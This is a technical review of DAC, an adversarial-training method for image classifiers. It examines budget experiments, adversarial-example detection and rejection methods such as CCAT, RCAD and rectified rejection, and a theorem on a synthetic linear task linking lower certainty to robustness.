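The search is still effective, and it takes little compute. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.88% to 50.49% and clean accuracy from 82.45% to 85.35%. Running ten separate PGD attacks per image gave almost the same robust accuracy, 50.43%, but took 22 minutes per epoch instead of 3.2. Random statistics lowered robust accuracy to 43.29%, so variety alone does not explain the gain. The complete method, which adds two more components, reached 52.02%, and about half of its gain over TRADES came from the search. In a 200-epoch run, it also showed much less robust overfitting than standard adversarial training.

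### How DAC responds to the budget

Zhang, Backes and Zhang varied the training and test budgets separately to see how each affects DAC's results on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Training budget | Test budget | Last checkpoint (%) | Best checkpoint (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 41.49 | 45.51 | 4.02 |
| 8 | 8 | 45.55 | 52.20 | 6.65 |
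| 12 | 8 | 47.96 | 53.32 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 4 | 66.03 | 70.09 | 4.06 |
| 8 | 12 | 29.91 | 34.88 | 4.97 |

A larger training budget improved both checkpoints, but with diminishing returns. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 added 6.69 points at the best checkpoint, and raising it again to 12/255 added only 1.12. At the last checkpoint, the gains were 4.06 and 2.41 points. The results for different test budgets are unsurprising, because an 8/255 attack can make every change that a 4/255 attack can.

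DAC does not make up for a weak training attack. With a training budget of 4/255, it roughly matched standard adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 at the last checkpoint, but fell 3.72 points short at the best checkpoint.

Training at 12/255 may lower clean accuracy while adding robustness, but Zhang, Backes and Zhang don't report clean accuracy for that budget. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the clean accuracy of TRADES fell from 82.45% at 8/255 to 79.37% at 12/255 and 74.89% at 16/255. The clean accuracy of their own method fell further, from 86.83% to 80.51% and then 75.78%.

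A larger budget can also make a network less robust if the training attack is too crude to make full use of it. Dong and colleagues trained networks with a single-step attack from a random starting point and tested them with 50-step PGD at the same budget. Robust accuracy fell from 46.15% at a budget of 8/255 to zero at 10/255, while clean accuracy rose from 84.07% to 86.32%. This sudden failure is called catastrophic overfitting and is a particular risk of single-step training. The network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones.

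For the budget experiments, Zhang, Backes and Zhang also report no results for standard adversarial training at 4/255 or 12/255, which would help to separate the effect of certainty from that of attack strength. Late in training, when the network classifies most altered training images correctly, a larger budget should make many of those examples less certain by pushing them towards the decision boundary. If standard training at 12/255 came close to DAC's 52.20% at 8/255, a stronger attack might provide much of the same benefit without DAC's additional update. A much lower result would strengthen the case for controlling certainty directly.

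## Classifying adversarial examples correctly and detecting them

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that DAC reduces certainty while maintaining the model's capability in "distinguishing adversarial examples". The phrase could mean giving an altered cat photograph the label "cat", or recognising that someone has altered the photograph. DAC trains the first ability, because its second step uses the original labels. The experiments outlined in the paper's introduction don't test detection.

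A model can classify adversarial examples correctly without being able to detect them, or the reverse. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and frog rejects an image as possibly adversarial when its top probability is below 0.7. The table shows how the network responds to four altered versions of a cat photograph.

| Logits | Predicted class | Top probability | Correct label? | Rejected? |
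|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | cat | 0.84 | yes | no |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | cat | 0.51 | yes | yes |
| (2, 3, 1) | dog | 0.67 | no | yes |
| (1, 4, 1) | dog | 0.91 | no | no |

In the first row, the network labels the photograph correctly and does not flag it as adversarial. In the third, it mislabels the photograph but flags it as adversarial. Only the last row is dangerous, because the network is wrong and confident.

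Low confidence is an imperfect sign of tampering. A blurred but unaltered photograph might also score 0.51, and rejecting it would be a false alarm if the system is meant to detect attacks but reasonable if it is meant to avoid errors. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, argue that avoiding errors is the better goal for adversarially trained networks. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every adversarial example, so the altered images and the misclassified images are almost the same set. An adversarially trained network can classify more than half of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard many correct answers.

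### Detectors and the attacks that defeated them

Detecting adversarial examples has proved difficult, although it once looked easier than classifying them correctly because it requires only a yes-or-no answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten proposed detectors and found ways around them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which detector was in use. The detectors relied on properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images, but the experiments showed that these properties are not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

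*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and records how the gaps between the logits change. With examples from standard attacks, the noise tended to push the logits back towards the true class, which revealed the alteration. This detector also failed once other researchers adapted the attack to it. They searched for altered images whose logits resembled those of an unaltered image from the wrong class, and the detector missed most of them.

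### Why robust detection is hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong detection results. It proves that anyone with a robust detector for attacks of size ε could use it to build a classifier that is about as robust against attacks of size ε/2.

The argument starts from a classifier combined with a detector. It assumes that this system accepts a given unaltered photograph and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

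Suppose an attacker alters a cat photograph by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered photograph, and so within ε of the original. By the second assumption, the classifier therefore correctly returns "cat".

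A detector that works up to 8/255 would therefore give a classifier that works up to 4/255. If the two assumptions hold for 80% of test images, the new classifier is robust on at least those images. The argument works for any distance in which two steps of ε/2 cannot add up to more than ε, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

The new classifier's search covers far too many images for any computer to check, so robust detection might still be easier than robust classification in practice. The theorem does show that detection is no easier in terms of training data, since the new classifier needs no more examples than the detector did.

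Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. The claims could still be true, but weak testing is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough that the detectors' designers missed.

### Training the network to lose confidence

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original, so that low confidence can warn of an attack. They suspected that standard adversarial training fails against unfamiliar attacks because it requires high confidence everywhere within the budget. The network has no sensible way to extend that confidence beyond the budget, so attacks often succeed just outside it.

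The training attack searches for the altered image with the highest probability for any one wrong class, since only a confident error can get past a confidence threshold. The network then learns from a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

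Here onehot($y$) gives the true class a probability of one, and δ is the change to the image. With ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues used, the target quickly becomes less certain as δ grows. With ten classes, the true class's target probability is 1 for the unaltered image, 0.41 when δ is a tenth of the maximum allowed size, and 0.10 when it is half. The loss is the cross-entropy, with this target for the altered half of each batch and the ordinary labels for the unaltered half.

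At the full budget, CCAT's target contains no information about the true class, so a network that met it could not tell an altered cat from an altered dog. CCAT therefore relies on rejecting such images rather than classifying them correctly. DAC also lowers certainty, but it still trains the network to label an altered cat "cat".

A network can be more accurate on clean images if it isn't trained to classify altered ones correctly. Suppose a dataset contains only two images, a cat and a dog, that are ε apart, and 30% of the examples are the cat. An attack can turn either image into the other, so standard adversarial training gives the network contradictory labels. The best it can do is label both images "dog", with an error of 30%. CCAT trains the network to make a uniform prediction on any image altered by ε, so only the unaltered examples determine each label, and the error drops to zero.

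For testing, Stutz and colleagues gave every network, including those with standard adversarial training, a threshold that rejected at most 1% of the unaltered images the network classified correctly. The table shows the robust error, here the error rate among images that an attack can get past the threshold. Training for both methods used equal numbers of unaltered and adversarial images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

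| Dataset | Test attack | Standard adversarial training (%) | CCAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT did much better than standard adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, which neither network was trained on. It also reduced the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 16.6% to 10.1% before any rejection. But it did worse against the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the type used in training. This is close to the setting in which Zhang and colleagues test DAC.

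CCAT's results also depend heavily on the attack. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on SVHN with 84 restarts in total and counted an image as an error if any run succeeded. CCAT's error was 23.6% under the most successful single run and 39.1% under all runs combined. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but its wider gap also suggests that a better attack could find more errors.

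Pang and colleagues later tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that kept at least 95% of correct answers. On the inputs it did not reject, its accuracy was 51.68% against 100-step PGD but only 34.21% against an attack that targets several wrong classes. With the same kind of threshold, TRADES's accuracy fell much less, from 57.62% to 53.69%.

### Lowering confidence to improve clean accuracy

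Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, also trained networks to be unsure about altered images, but their aim was better accuracy on ordinary ones. Their method, RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), takes one step along the gradient of the loss, about ten times larger than usual. The result no longer resembles the original image, so the method does not ask the network to name its class. The loss combines the usual cross-entropy on the clean image with a reward for entropy on the altered one:

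$$L_{\text{RCAD}} = -\ln p(y\mid x) - \lambda\,\mathcal H\big(p(\cdot\mid \tilde x)\big), \qquad \tilde x = x-\alpha\nabla_x \ln p(y\mid x)$$

The implied target for the altered image is therefore a uniform distribution. On most datasets, the step size α was 0.5 and the weight λ was 0.02.

The reasoning is that networks learn features that match the training labels only by chance, and that adversarial directions contain many such features. A large step exaggerates them, and training the network to be less confident on the resulting images makes it rely less on those features. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 95.7% with RCAD, 95.2% with ordinary training and 93.1% with single-step adversarial training. The gain was larger with less data. With only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-100, RCAD raised accuracy from 28.5% to 30.4%.

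The method needs a large step. In a linear toy problem with 20 training examples, a tiny step left the classifier relying more on noise than before. The altered points still contained the feature that really predicted the label, so the classifier had to unlearn that feature too. DAC carries the same risk because it lowers certainty on images that still look like cats, but its training on the true labels should help counter this.

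RCAD uses low confidence only during training and sets no threshold for rejecting images. Its robustness results also show little, because the single-step attack used on CIFAR-10 was too weak to separate robust networks from fragile ones. Under that attack, RCAD scored 93.0% and a network with ordinary training scored 88.3%.

### Rejecting errors instead of attacks

Pang and colleagues aim to reject the images a network misclassifies, whether or not someone has altered them. The ideal score would be what they call true confidence, the probability the network assigns to the true class. In one test, an adversarially trained network classified 53.58% of PGD-10 examples correctly. Rejecting images by ordinary confidence, with a threshold that kept at least 95% of the correct answers, raised accuracy on the remaining images to 57.23%. Rejecting them by true confidence raised it to 88.75%.

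True confidence works so well because probabilities sum to one. If the top class has a probability above 0.5 and is correct, true confidence is also above 0.5. If that class is wrong, the other classes together have a probability below 0.5, so true confidence is below 0.5 too. But computing true confidence for a new image requires already knowing its label.

The proposed method, rectified rejection, estimates the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. It trains a small extra network that takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying $A(x)$ by the ordinary confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, gives the rectified confidence. For an altered cat image with the logits (2, 3, 1), the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.665 and "cat" 0.245, so the ideal value of $A(x)$ is 0.245/0.665, or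 about 0.37. For a correctly classified image, the ideal value is 1.

Training uses ordinary adversarial examples with their true labels. It adds a second loss, the binary cross-entropy between rectified and true confidence, to the usual classification loss. The classifier therefore still learns to label an altered image of a cat as a cat, which CCAT does not train it to do at the full perturbation budget.

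Pang and colleagues prove that two thresholds together can separate correct predictions from wrong ones if $A$ is accurate enough. The proof assumes that $A$ is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value and covers only images with a confidence $c$ above 1/(2−ξ). For a correct prediction, $A$ is at least 1−ξ/2, so the rectified confidence is at least $c(1-\xi/2)$, which is above 0.5. For a wrong prediction, the true confidence is at most $1-c$, so the rectified confidence is at most $1-c+c\,\xi/2$, which is below 0.5. With ξ = 0.1, the network has to be more than 53% confident for the guarantee to apply.

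In practice, nobody knows ξ for a new image, and only about half of the adversarial examples in the experiments met the conditions. The measured gains were small. Against 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, using rectified rejection instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy after rejection from 57.30% to 58.21%. Rectified rejection also beat the earlier rejection methods under five attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the rejection score. It still fell far short of what true confidence could achieve, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorem.

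### Whether robust networks know when they are wrong

Selective classification means letting a model abstain when it is unsure. Sournac and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether more robust networks are also better at this. They trained PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with seven methods, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. They tested the networks on clean images, adversarial examples, and images with common corruptions such as noise and blur.

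Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. To compute it, they rank the test images from most to least certain and accept them in that order. At each point, the generalised risk is the share of all test images that are both accepted and misclassified. If 6,000 of 10,000 images have been accepted and 900 of those are misclassified, the risk is 9%. AUGRC averages this risk over every possible cut-off, so lower is better.

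The score depends on both the number of errors and how well uncertainty identifies them. If $a$ is the accuracy and $r$ is the chance that a random error looks more uncertain than a random correct answer (a quantity known as AUROC), then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-a)\left[a(1-r)+\frac{1-a}{2}\right]$$

For example, standard adversarial training with basic augmentation had an accuracy of 51.63% under AutoAttack and an AUROC of 97.49%. The formula gives an AUGRC of 12.3%. A perfect ranking would only have reduced it to 11.7%, so nearly all of this score comes from the number of errors.

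The table averages results on clean images and under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) alters the network's weights as well as the images during training. IKL-AT is related to TRADES but measures the gap between clean and adversarial predictions differently. EV-AT is Sournac and colleagues' method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC (%) | AUROC (%) |
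|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05 | 7.85 | 90.9 |
| Standard adversarial training with AWP | 68.07 | 8.02 | 89.2 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 8.00 | 85.2 |
| TRADES with AWP | 70.29 | 7.68 | 86.4 |
| EV-AT | 71.84 | 6.52 | 90.3 |

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better rejection. IKL-AT was 1.85 points more accurate than standard adversarial training, but its errors were harder to identify and its AUGRC was slightly worse. EV-AT had the best accuracy and the best AUGRC. Its AUROC was no higher than that of standard adversarial training, so its better AUGRC relative to that method came from making fewer errors. EV-AT was also more accurate than IKL-AT, and its errors were easier to identify.

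Testing with AutoAttack probably makes rejection look easier than it is. Pang and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. The test set then mixes altered images that the network gets wrong with unaltered ones that it gets right, so a method that can tell altered images from unaltered ones can also tell errors from correct answers. This would explain why standard adversarial training with basic augmentation had an AUROC of 97.49% under attack but only 86.78% on clean images.

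Results with 100-step PGD support this explanation. PGD was a weaker attack than AutoAttack, at least against IKL-AT and EV-AT, which were more accurate under it. Yet with Cutout augmentation, which hides part of each training image, standard adversarial training had a worse AUGRC under PGD (15.54%) than under AutoAttack (12.20%). EV-AT's lead also shrank. When every method used entropy as its rejection score, EV-AT had an AUGRC of 13.14% on the PGD examples, just ahead of TRADES with AWP at 13.41%.

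### How EV-AT represents uncertainty

Where a standard classifier outputs a single set of class probabilities, EV-AT outputs a Dirichlet distribution over them. For each class $k$, the network produces an amount of evidence $e_k$ that cannot be negative, and from this the method computes

$$\alpha_k = e_k+1, \qquad S=\sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \bar\pi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The averages $\bar\pi_k$ are the class probabilities, and $S$ measures the total strength of the evidence. Suppose the evidence for cat, dog and frog is 8, 1 and 0. Then α is (9, 2, 1), $S$ is 12, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. If α were (90, 20, 10), the probabilities would be the same but $S$ would be 120, so the prediction would be much more certain. With no evidence, every class has the same probability.

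Sournac and colleagues analyse rejection by the entropy of the averages. This rule ignores the strength $S$, so it treats the first two cases alike. The strength can still affect the result through training, which uses the full α values.

The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y) + \beta\,D(\ln\alpha,\;\ln\alpha^{\text{adv}})$$

The first part applies to the clean image, rewarding a high probability for the true class and penalising evidence for the wrong ones. The second part, the alignment loss, is the gap between the logarithms of the clean and adversarial α values, measured as in IKL-AT. The training attack searches for the largest gap without using the label, and the weights are updated to reduce it.

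Working with logarithms limits relative changes. If an attack cannot change any $\ln\alpha_k$ by more than 0.1, it cannot raise any class probability by more than about 22%. In tests with AugMix, another augmentation method, aligning the probabilities themselves reduced average accuracy from 71.51% to 64.64% and raised AUGRC from 6.67% to 10.43%.

Some of EV-AT's success comes from adversarial weight perturbation. Without it, accuracy with AugMix fell to 68.46% and AUGRC rose to 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% of standard adversarial training. IKL-AT also uses weight perturbation and has the same learning-rate schedule, so EV-AT's lead over IKL-AT is better evidence that the Dirichlet outputs help than its lead over standard adversarial training.

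### Whether alignment hides an attack

TRADES, IKL-AT and EV-AT all train a network to give an altered image the same output as the original. If they succeeded completely, the two outputs would be identical, and a detector that used only the outputs could do no better than guess. CCAT requires the opposite, since its warning depends on clean and altered images getting very different outputs.

Classifying adversarial examples correctly need not remove the signal for rejecting errors. Sournac and colleagues show that if an attack can change the entropy of a network's prediction by at most $h$, it can reverse the decision to accept or reject an image only when the entropy before the attack is within $h$ of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and $h = 0.1$, an ambiguous photograph with an entropy of 0.8 stays rejected after the attack, and a clear one with an entropy of 0.3 stays accepted.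 The guarantee doesn't cover the label, so the network would also keep accepting an image that it had confidently misclassified before the attack.

Losing the ability to detect attacks may matter little to someone who only wants correct labels, because a well-aligned network gives the altered cat image the same label as the original. Someone who wants to know whether an attack is under way would have to examine the pixels or the network's internal features. Aligning the outputs does not directly restrict these, but a detector that used them would still have to withstand attacks designed to evade it.

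On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that networks given standard adversarial training were only slightly less confident on adversarial examples than on clean images, which leaves little difference to use for detection. DAC could widen or narrow this gap, since its two steps can push certainty about adversarial examples in opposite directions. Comparing a DAC-trained network's certainty on clean and adversarial test images would show whether low certainty could still help detect attacks.

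## The theorem linking lower certainty to robustness

Most of the evidence for training on less certain adversarial examples is experimental, but Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a classification task simple enough that robust accuracy has an exact formula.

### The synthetic task

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task to show that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features. The first feature is strong and equals $y$ with probability $p$ (more than one half) and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.

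With $p = 0.9$, $d = 100$ and η = 0.1, the strong feature alone gives the right label 90% of the time. A single weak feature gives it only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 100 is right 84% of the time. With a large enough η, the sum would be right more often than the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues calculate that the average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time once η reaches $3/\sqrt d$, which is 0.3 here.

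The attack shifts every weak feature by ε against the label, so its mean becomes $(\eta-\varepsilon)y$. At ε = η the weak features carry no information, and at ε = 2η they look as if they came from the other class, so a classifier that relies on them fails. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $p\delta/(1-p)$ against ℓ∞ attacks of size 2η or more. With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

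Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier with one adjustable parameter, $w > 0$:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2+\dots+x_{d+1}}{w}\right)$$

A larger $w$ means less reliance on the weak features. Write $a = d(\eta-\varepsilon)$ for how far the sum of the weak features leans towards the true label, on average, after the attack. The robust accuracy is then

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a+w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

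where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first term covers examples whose strong feature is right, which the classifier gets wrong only if the weak features outvote it. The second covers examples whose strong feature is wrong, where the weak features have to come to the rescue.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem compares training shifts of different sizes. Its conditions are that the training shift ε lies between $\eta - w/d$ and η, and that the test shift $\varepsilon_{te}$ lies between η and 2η. The classifier takes one gradient step with learning rate α on the shifted examples:

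$$\hat w = w + \alpha\,\nabla_w R_\varepsilon(w)$$

Theorem 1 shows that as ε rises within its range, the original classifier becomes less certain on the training examples, and the updated classifier's robust accuracy under the test shift increases. Less certain training examples therefore correspond to a more robust updated classifier.

**Certainty falls as ε rises.** Zhang and colleagues define certainty for this task from the four combinations of true label and predicted label. Two of these are correct predictions, each with probability $R/2$, and two are errors, each with probability $(1-R)/2$. Averaging the squares of the four probabilities gives

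$$AC = \frac{2R^2-2R+1}{8}$$

This is smallest, at 1/16, when $R$ is one half. A larger shift always lowers $R$, but at ε = η the robust accuracy is still above one half, because the strong feature is correct more than half the time. So $R$ falls towards one half over the whole range, and certainty falls with it.

**The updated weight grows with ε.** The gradient is

$$\nabla_w R_\varepsilon(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[p\,\phi\!\left(\frac{a+w}{\sqrt d}\right) - (1-p)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{a-w}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]$$

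where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. Each term measures how many examples sit right at the decision boundary. The first counts those whose strong feature is right, which a larger $w$ would correct, and the second counts those whose strong feature is wrong, which a larger $w$ would spoil. As ε rises from $\eta - w/d$ to η, $a$ falls from $w$ to 0. The argument of the first density moves towards the peak of the bell and that of the second moves away from it, so the gradient grows.

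**Test robustness grows with the weight.** Under the test shift the weak features point, on average, towards the wrong class. Relying on them less can only help, and the derivative of test accuracy with respect to $\hat w$ is positive. (This needs $\hat w$ to stay positive. The theorem allows any α above zero, but a large enough step could break the condition when the gradient is negative.)

### A worked example

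The table applies the formulas to the example above, starting from $w = 5$. For this $w$, the theorem covers training shifts from 0.05 to 0.10. The last column gives robust accuracy under a test shift of 0.15 after one step with a learning rate of α = 100, which is large enough to make the effect visible. Before the step, this accuracy is 46.6%.

| Training shift ε | Robust accuracy $R$ | Certainty | Gradient on $w$ | Test accuracy after the step (%) |
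|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.104 | 0.008 | 49.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.807 | 0.086 | 0.018 | 52.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.653 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 56.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.466 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 57.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.074 | 0.030 | 56.7 |

At ε = 0.05, $a$ is 5 and the robust accuracy is 0.9 × Φ(1) + 0.1 × Φ(0) ≈ 0.757 + 0.050 = 0.807. The gradient is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.242 − 0.1 × 0.399) ≈ 0.018. At ε = 0.10, $a$ is 0, both densities are 0.352, and the gradient is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.352 ≈ 0.028. Between these two rows, certainty falls by a fifth and the gradient rises by more than half, consistent with the theorem.

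### The extension to ℓ∞ perturbations

Theorem 1 leaves the strong feature untouched, whereas a real ℓ∞ attack can change every input value. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second version, Theorem 3. They first show that the worst ℓ∞ attack on this classifier shifts all $d+1$ features by ε against the label, which changes the robust accuracy to

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a+w(1-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-w(1+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

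The conclusions are the same as before, and so are the three steps, but the conditions are more demanding:

- The test shift must lie between η and $2p-1$. A larger $w$ now also magnifies the damage to the strong feature, and beyond $2p-1$ that damage could outweigh the benefit.
- The training shift must be above zero and at most $d\eta/(w+d)$. A further upper limit keeps the gradient growing with ε.
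- The starting weight must exceed $\tfrac12\big[\sqrt{(d+d\eta)^2+16d}-(d-d\eta)\big]$.

In the example, the last condition requires a $w$ above 13.5, so the classifier with $w = 5$ does not meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At $w = 5$ the gradient still rises with the shift, from 0.008 with no attack to 0.025 at ε = 0.095. The extension makes the attack more realistic, but it keeps the linear classifier, the single step and the same formula for certainty.

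### Certainty or attack strength

In these theorems, certainty depends only on robust accuracy, not on the logit variance that DAC lowers. A classifier with 65% robust accuracy therefore has the same certainty whether its logits are large or small. With two classes, the formula equals 1/16 plus a quarter of the squared label-level variance, the measure based on the heatmaps.

For the first step of Theorem 1 the substitution turns out to be harmless. If the two logits are plus and minus half the classifier's score, their average variance is

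$$\frac14\left[1+\frac{2(2p-1)a}{w}+\frac{d+a^2}{w^2}\right]$$

which also falls as the shift rises to η. In the example it drops from 1.90 at ε = 0.05 to 1.25 at ε = 0.10.

A more serious problem is that the theorem lowers certainty by strengthening the attack. Within the theorem's range, certainty always falls as the attack gets stronger, so the result cannot separate their effects. Outside that range, certainty starts rising again after a shift of about 0.141, where robust accuracy passes one half, but the gradient keeps growing until about 0.157. The table shows this more clearly. The classifier is more certain at ε = 0.20 than at ε = 0.10 (0.074 against 0.068), yet the step is larger and the updated classifier is more robust. The extra certainty did no harm there, although it was mostly certainty about the wrong label.

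Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, had already used the same classifier to study attack strength, with no mention of certainty. In their version the strong feature is more reliable for one class than for the other. They prove that the best $w$ for training against a shift ε increases with ε up to η. When both classes have the same $p$, the best value is

$$w^* = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}$$

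In the example this is 11 with no attack and 22 at ε = 0.05, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.10. Theorem 1 can therefore be read as a first step towards a result about stronger attacks. This suggests that training against a stronger shift makes this classifier rely less on weak features, at least until the shift makes those features useless.

The interpretation based on certainty is partly right, because the gradient depends on examples at the decision boundary, where a classifier is least certain. But the important quantity is how many of those examples have a reliable strong feature, and an average of certainty over all examples cannot measure this number.

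Wei and colleagues also ran standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, testing with PGD-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' budget experiments lack this comparison with larger budgets. Budgets above 8/255 raised robust accuracy at the last epoch but did not significantly improve it at the best one. Around the peak, larger budgets helped the easy classes and hurt the hard ones. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, DAC raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by about three points. The training recipes may differ, but this suggests that DAC does something a larger budget does not. That counts in favour of the method, though Theorem 1 does not explain it.

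### Lowering certainty through the weights

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the theorem does not lower certainty through the weights, as DAC does: because ε alone determines the adversarial examples in the synthetic task, they have no need to look for a less certain model. Nothing prevents applying DAC's two updates to the task, however, with λ as the step size of the first:

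$$w' = w - \lambda\,\nabla_w AC, \qquad \hat w = w' + \alpha\,\nabla_w R_\varepsilon(w')$$

The gradient of certainty is $\tfrac12(R-\tfrac12)\nabla_w R$, so when $R$ is above one half, lowering certainty also lowers robust accuracy. In the example, the first update reduces $w$, which makes the classifier rely more on the weak features.

Suppose ε is 0.10 and the first update takes $w$ from 5 to 4. Certainty falls from 0.068 to 0.066, and the gradient for the second update grows from 0.0282 to 0.0295, so the less certain classifier learns slightly faster. But the gain is far too small to make up for the first update's reduction in $w$. With α = 100, the two updates end at a $w$ of 6.9 and a test accuracy of 53.1%, whereas the second update alone would reach 7.8 and 56.0%. The ideal classifier for this task, which ignores the weak features, has a certainty of 0.10 under any of these shifts.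 It is more certain than the fragile classifier at ε = 0.10 because it is right more often.

If one uses logit variance, whether DAC's first update improves robustness depends on how one writes the classifier. With Zhang and colleagues' score, raising $w$ shrinks the weak features' contribution and lowers the variance, so the update would improve robustness. Multiplying the score by $w$ changes no prediction, but raising $w$ then increases the variance, so the same update would reduce robustness.

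The example shows that Theorem 1 gives no mathematical support to DAC's first update, but it doesn't imply that DAC should fail on images. A classifier with one parameter can become less certain only by changing that parameter, while a deep network has millions of weights and may be able to lower its certainty without losing what it has learned.

### One step and unlimited data

The single gradient step is another limitation, though perhaps a smaller one. If the shift stays fixed, repeated small steps move $w$ towards the best value for that shift, and this value also grows with ε. Problems arise when the attack responds to the classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) studies a closely related linear task in which attacker and classifier take turns playing their best response. When the budget is at least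 as large as a weak feature's mean, the attack can reverse that feature's direction. The classifier then stops using the feature or gives it the opposite sign, and the next attack reverses it again. With enough weak features and strong enough regularisation, training never converges. In a synthetic experiment, their adversarially trained classifier reached perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

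The same task has a stable solution, in which the attack shifts each weak feature only until its mean is zero and the classifier gives these features no weight. In Zhang and colleagues' task, this shift is ε = η, the upper end of the range in Theorem 1. Balcan and colleagues thus give a reason to prefer a moderate attack over the strongest one, which is that the moderate attack removes misleading information. This reason does not involve the classifier's certainty.

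Theorem 1 also assumes that the gradient is computed from the exact distribution, as if the training set were infinite. This leaves no gap between training and test examples, so robust overfitting cannot occur. "Robust generalization" in the theorem means coping with a test shift at least as large as the training shift, whereas the main image experiments use the same budget for both and measure how well robustness carries over to new images. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves that, for a high-dimensional linear task, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy when examples are scarce, even though it helps when they are plentiful. That paper studies perceptible perturbations, whereas those in the CIFAR-10 experiments are faint.

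## How robustness is measured on image benchmarks

Theorem 1 doesn't cover DAC's first update, so the argument for the method relies on measured robust accuracy, which depends on the attack as well as the network. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every permitted change. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so a single image has about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions, of which PGD-20 tries about 20.

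An attack that changes the network's label for an image proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because another attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and testing the surviving images with further attacks can lower the measured value but not raise it.

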